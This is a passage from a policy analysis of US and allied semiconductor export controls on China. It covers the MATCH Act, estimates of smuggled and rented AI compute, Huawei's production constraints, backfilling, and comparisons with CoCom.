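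Supporters also want to end the delays that have let Chinese buyers stockpile, but the bill would create another by giving allies up to 300 days to act. At this year's rate, ASML would earn about €6 billion from China in 240 days, even if its customers did not rush to buy. Officials would have to explain what they have done about stockpiling only if they asked for an extension. The Dutch could limit stockpiling by refusing licences in the meantime, but they have little reason to do so for a bill they oppose, and the immersion machines outside their control list don't need a licence.

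### Sovereignty, substitution, shortages and bargaining

The Dutch objection to foreign control of their companies has a practical basis. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would decide whether Dutch licensing was strict enough and could take over the licensing if it was not. The US itself objected in October 2025 when China claimed control over foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The US can answer that Taiwanese and Korean companies already live under the foreign direct product rule, so the Netherlands and Japan would be losing a privilege. It can also argue that ASML uses American technology and that a supplier may set conditions on its use. Both arguments are legally reasonable, but neither gives the Dutch government much reason to cooperate on anything the rule does not cover.

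Dutch politicians also complain of a double standard, because the United States lets American firms sell AI chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, would only partly address this complaint, since it would apparently still allow sales of the H200.

Critics of the bill, including ASML, warn that it would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign tools. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers already account for over a quarter of the country's tool sales this year. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the same article says that if servicing were banned, a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, might take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff, and learn from dismantling the equipment and studying its data. According to ChinaTalk, most of the engineers who maintain ASML and Tokyo Electron machines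 in China are Chinese and would stay there, though spare parts would be harder to replace.

Supporters can reply that China began replacing foreign tools long before the bill. The licensing compromise on servicing also weakens the objection, because ASML could keep its staff and control of its data in plants where Washington allowed it to work. But the risk would return if BIS refused most applications, as a presumption of denial suggests it would.

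The bill could also make older chips scarcer. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Older kinds of memory would also be scarcer, just as buyers hope new Chinese supply will lower prices. Existing machines would keep running, and ASML could sell the machines withheld from China to chipmakers in Europe, Japan or the United States. But a new plant takes two or three years to build, so those sales would not prevent a shortage in 2028. Over a longer period, it might be worth paying more for chips made elsewhere, as carmakers may have concluded after China blocked Nexperia's exports.

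The MATCH Act would take away some of a president's freedom to bargain with China. BIS can now tighten or relax equipment controls whenever the White House decides, and the Trump administration suspended the affiliates rule to restore rare earth shipments. The act would write the core of the equipment controls into law until late 2031, almost three years after Trump's term ends. A president could not offer to drop them in exchange for minerals, so Beijing would have less reason to make concessions.

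Many of the bill's supporters see this as an advantage, because they do not trust the White House to keep security controls out of trade talks. The law could also help American negotiators in The Hague or Tokyo, who could truthfully say that controls would follow if talks failed. The executive branch would keep some discretion, because a presumption of denial still lets officials approve applications for machines or servicing. For example, a president could approve repairs at SMIC one licence at a time as a concession to Beijing.

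## How much the gaps between countries have helped China obtain AI computing power

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, but Chinese companies also get AI computing power by buying finished chips and by renting chips in other countries. Purchases fall almost entirely under American law. Washington claims control over practically every advanced AI chip in the world, so the laws of Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore mainly affect how likely smugglers are to get away with it. Renting was legal almost everywhere until November 2026. Making chips in China is the only route that depends heavily on allied governments, because Chinese factories need Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones.

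Researchers compare China's sources of computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Huawei's newest processor as about half of one. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues chips like the H20. About one million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, five times as many as Huawei made, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But most were cut-down models, and all the H20s that China imported before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025 equal only about 220,000 H100s.

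### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000. It discounts this total for false allegations and for shipments that may not have reached China, then scales it up for undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), giving about 700,000.

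The weakest assumption is the detection rate. The researchers guessed that the known cases make up about 25% of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The known cases are uncertain too. They include about 111,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia processors that belong to Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, and that Nvidia failed to find in an audit. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If so, the known total falls by about two-fifths. But Grunewald also cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, some of which may overlap with the company's own purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

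Other estimates differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The outlet converts this to 1.5 million B200s by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. With the rest of the server included, a B200 in a working data centre accounts for nearly twice that much power, so the figure could mean about 800,000 chips, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That would still exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

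Nvidia says diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Diversion could still be a serious problem, because court cases cover only what prosecutors have found, and Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of what is physically in China.

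Customs data suggest that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 processors at the prices in the Super Micro case.

American law already prohibited these shipments, so matching rules elsewhere would have helped mainly by adding local investigators and penalties. In Taiwan's prosecution, 74 of the 130 servers reached China, each with eight B300s. Together they held about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate. Taiwan's lack of an export offence has probably mattered more than this share, because Super Micro's office there also features in the much larger American case, but most of the known routes run through Southeast Asia.

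### Computing power rented abroad

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million that could be available to rent, which is an upper limit on China's use. Reported deals give a lower limit of 670,000. King thinks the real figure is close to the lower limit, and a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave about 1 million.

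Some individual deals are large. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). Their combined TPP is 540 million, 45 times what a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need an American licence. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to the same article. That is enough to adapt an existing model, but training a leading one from scratch would take far more.

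Megaspeed's internal records list $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. One $1.52 billion order, involving a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, was for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. The systems cost about $3.5 million each, so they were probably racks of 72 processors, which would put the order at about 32,000 chips. The records do not show who used the computing power, or that any hardware reached China. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and the subsidiary on 23 November 2026. Alibaba says it never diverted chips.

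Japan could have restricted Tencent's deal but had no rule for doing so, and neither did the United States. Tan writes that BIS could have made limits on remote access a condition of its chip export licences but chose not to. Chinese companies could even rent chips in data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export. The November rule covers only data centres abroad, so they still can. Tan suspects that they have mostly avoided doing so because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor computers in the United States.

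| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production, to the end of 2025 | About 1.3 million | Not given |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented | 670,000 to 1 million | Up to 9 million |

These add up to between 2.6 and 3 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also reached 2.8 million by estimating demand instead of supply, but it acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. By the table's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's computing power, close to the "almost half" that Grunewald gives.

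Both routes therefore depend more on weak American enforcement and missing American rules than on differences between American and allied law. Washington's decisions on legal sales could matter even more. The American think tank IFP projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if China could buy the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington did not approve B30A sales, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of the older H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences.

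### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI processors in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. The gap is much wider in computing power, where Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of the estimates' ranges, Huawei reaches only 6%.

Official American figures are lower. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported a government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 processors in China in 2025. Epoch AI's count may be higher partly because it includes processors assembled from foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found silicon made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

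Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory Huawei can get.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, but slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling figures are the least reliable because the researchers treated unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, then estimated the quantity by assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. The chips attributed to this memory are a small part of the total.

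The 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese memory come to 990,000 processors, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 2% of Nvidia's output for the year. They are the clearest measure of what Chinese factories can produce with the machines they have bought.

### Why the scarcest part sets the total

AI processor output depends on whichever part runs out first. Suppose a company makes one million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and 40% of them work. If each processor needs two dies, the 400,000 working dies are enough for 200,000 processors. But if each processor also needs eight stacks of HBM and the company can get one million stacks, it can finish only 125,000 processors.

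processors = the smaller of (1,000,000 × 0.40 ÷ 2) and (1,000,000 ÷ 8) = 125,000

Better lithography would not raise this number. If the yield doubled to 80%, the company would have dies for 400,000 processors but memory for only 125,000. An extra 100,000 memory stacks would let it finish 12,500 more processors.

Huawei's position in 2026 looks similar. SMIC, which makes its dies, does not publish its yields, and Epoch AI's figures are assumptions. They start from a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die:

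yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

This gives a yield of about 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950, and about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C. Smaller dies also fit more closely on a wafer. By this estimate, a wafer provides enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, which probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller.

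At those yields, the 1.5 million processors would need about 100,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres or less at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 in 2026. At the 2026 rate, Huawei would need less than two months of SMIC's advanced production. SMIC has other work, and some processors fail in packaging, but even if Huawei needed twice as many wafers, SMIC would have a lot of spare capacity.

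China also has plenty of lithography machines for this purpose. It had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by early 2026, according to the Vietnamese news site VietTimes. An immersion machine that processes 300 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can make about 5,000 exposures a day. If each wafer of AI chips needs 50 exposures, one machine can handle 100 wafers a day, or 3,000 a month, and SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month would occupy about 20 machines. This is a rough estimate, since not all of the 343 machines will be accurate enough for the hardest layers. But most of them must be making memory and older chips, and a ban on new machines would not soon stop SMIC from making Huawei's dies, though a ban on spare parts might.

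The committee's 2025 report credits the equipment controls with more success. It says China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips has risen. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figures, but both sources show that SMIC remains far smaller than TSMC. The controls have also limited the quality of China's chips. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips.

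### Memory

Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM by the time the American controls on it took effect, according to Epoch AI. Most were older stacks, and a 910C uses eight of them. After losses and sales to other companies, the stockpile was enough for between one and two million processors. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

These purchases were legal because the United States did not control HBM until December 2024 and South Korea had no rule of its own. Huawei could make so many processors in 2025 because of the memory stockpile and the TSMC dies that reached it through Sophgo. Neither depended on differences between American rules and Dutch or Japanese ones.

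When the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend much more on CXMT, the Chinese memory maker. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Foreign machines affect the production of HBM, the scarcest part. VietTimes reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026 without EUV, by exposing the same layer repeatedly on DUV machines. Making HBM also requires etching deep vertical holes through the silicon for the wires that connect the stacked chips. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam Research's machines for this step but not Tokyo Electron's.

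Dutch and Japanese decisions will therefore probably matter more to China's AI computing power in 2028 than they did in 2025, but they would not by themselves bring Huawei's output up to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that to about 11% and cost more than $40 billion. Under very optimistic assumptions about China's memory makers, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

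Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed, but by that measure its output with Chinese HBM is still only 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### How much backfilling weakens a control

When only one country controls a product, a short formula gives the effect of backfilling. Let s be the controlling country's share of supply and f the fraction of that share that others replace. Total supply then falls by:

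s × (1 − f)

With s = 40% and f = 75%, the fall is 40% × 25% = 10%.

A 40% share is realistic for American chipmaking equipment, since the three large American toolmakers earned about $19 billion of the $49 billion that China spent in 2025. The 75% is invented, because f differs from tool to tool. The value of f may be close to zero at first, while factories test the replacements, and then rise.

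The formula shows why Washington wants its allies to adopt the same controls. Chinese toolmakers won about a fifth of the country's spending on wafer-processing equipment in 2025, and most of the rest went to American, Dutch and Japanese firms. If all three countries stopped selling to China, s would be close to 80%, and nearly all the replacements would have to come from Chinese firms. If those firms replaced a quarter of the lost equipment, supply would fall by 60%. No government proposes to stop all equipment sales, but the same reasoning applies to controls on a narrower list of tools.

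The controls have done little to reduce China's total purchases of chipmaking equipment. China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives China's share of revenue that year as 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials. Applied to the companies' published revenue, shares like these imply that China spent roughly $20 billion with the three American firms, $11 billion with ASML and $6 billion to $7 billion with Tokyo Electron. So the American firms, which face the strictest rules, still sold more to China than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined, mostly to factories that those rules don't restrict.

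Tokyo Electron and ASML replaced some American sales to Chinese companies on US restriction lists. US controls on these companies also had gaps. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020 under a permissive licensing policy, then granted licences to supply it with equipment.

The formula assumes that one machine can replace another, so it fails when a tool has no substitute. A country with 40% of the market might supply 40% of every type of machine, or every machine of certain types. In the second case, no number of etching tools from other countries would replace a missing inspection tool. A new factory could not open at all, even though spending on equipment might fall by only 40%.

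Immersion lithography comes close to this. ASML aims to build about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and 169 in 2027, according to Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly*. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If half of ASML's machines would otherwise go to China, Chinese machines could replace about 8% of that half in 2026 and 24% in 2027. This assumes the Chinese machines work equally well, which they probably won't for some time.

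The formula can also exaggerate the effect of a control, because factories can change their methods as well as their suppliers. China lost its entire supply of EUV machines, but SMIC still makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines. Huawei plans to get around its next limit by stacking layers of logic, and expects to do this in its AI processors from 2030. According to Epoch AI, the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

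### CoCom

CoCom (1949–1994), the Cold War forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement, was better equipped to prevent backfilling. It included nearly all the countries that made advanced technology, and its members could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. The United States also pressured neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria, whose companies could otherwise have resold American technology.

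Technology still leaked to the Soviet Union through spies, front companies and CoCom members such as Japan, where Toshiba Machine broke the rules. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360 computers, but its machines remained years behind Western ones. This is some evidence that leaky controls can preserve a lead, although a planned economy with little consumer demand for electronics would probably have lagged anyway.

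CoCom's members also gave up far fewer sales. The Soviet bloc was never an important customer for Western chipmaking equipment, whereas China provided 39% of the five toolmakers' revenue in 2024. A Dutch minister in 1980 could veto a sale to Moscow without worrying about harm to a large national company. China has a huge domestic market for chips and hundreds of imported machines to learn from, so the Soviet case may be a poor guide to how fast China will catch up.

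### Self-reliance

Like ASML, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that export controls speed up the development of Chinese replacements, in his case for AI chips. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but there is some evidence for Huang's argument. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete the run. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to help Huawei fix such problems, which Epoch AI thinks could improve Huawei's software faster than its published plans suggest.

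The usual reply is that China was trying to replace foreign technology long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap, described in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, and for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The Big Fund, a state investment fund for chips, put in about $52 billion in its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, and has since added about $48 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that tighter controls would change little, because Beijing already gives the programme high priority and Chinese toolmakers may not be able to absorb more money.

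The programme began before the controls, so the controls did not create it, but they may have accelerated it. By 2020, after five years of targets and heavy spending, Chinese toolmakers had only 6% of their home market, according to the committee. By 2023 they had 14%. In between, the United States cut off Huawei, listed SMIC and restricted equipment for advanced factories. Some of the growth would have happened anyway as Chinese tools improved, but the controls also gave the programme customers.

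The effect differs a lot between tools. Chinese firms have gained quickly in etching, where they already had usable machines. In lithography, they missed the 2025 target for immersion machines and are now beginning low-volume production. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own EUV machines in useful numbers before 2030. China had about as much reason to replace ASML as to replace Lam Research, so the difference is probably that lithography machines are harder to make than etching machines.

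This favours controls on the machines that are hardest to copy. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) recommends refusing lithography exports to the whole of China by default and restricting ASML's servicing of immersion machines already there. The proposal would still give Shanghai Aishengna customers it could not otherwise win. But the company would make five machines this year and perhaps 20 next year, and Chinese chipmakers that wanted more would have no other supplier. A similar ban on ordinary etching tools would cost American and Japanese firms billions of dollars and mostly send the orders to Naura and AMEC.
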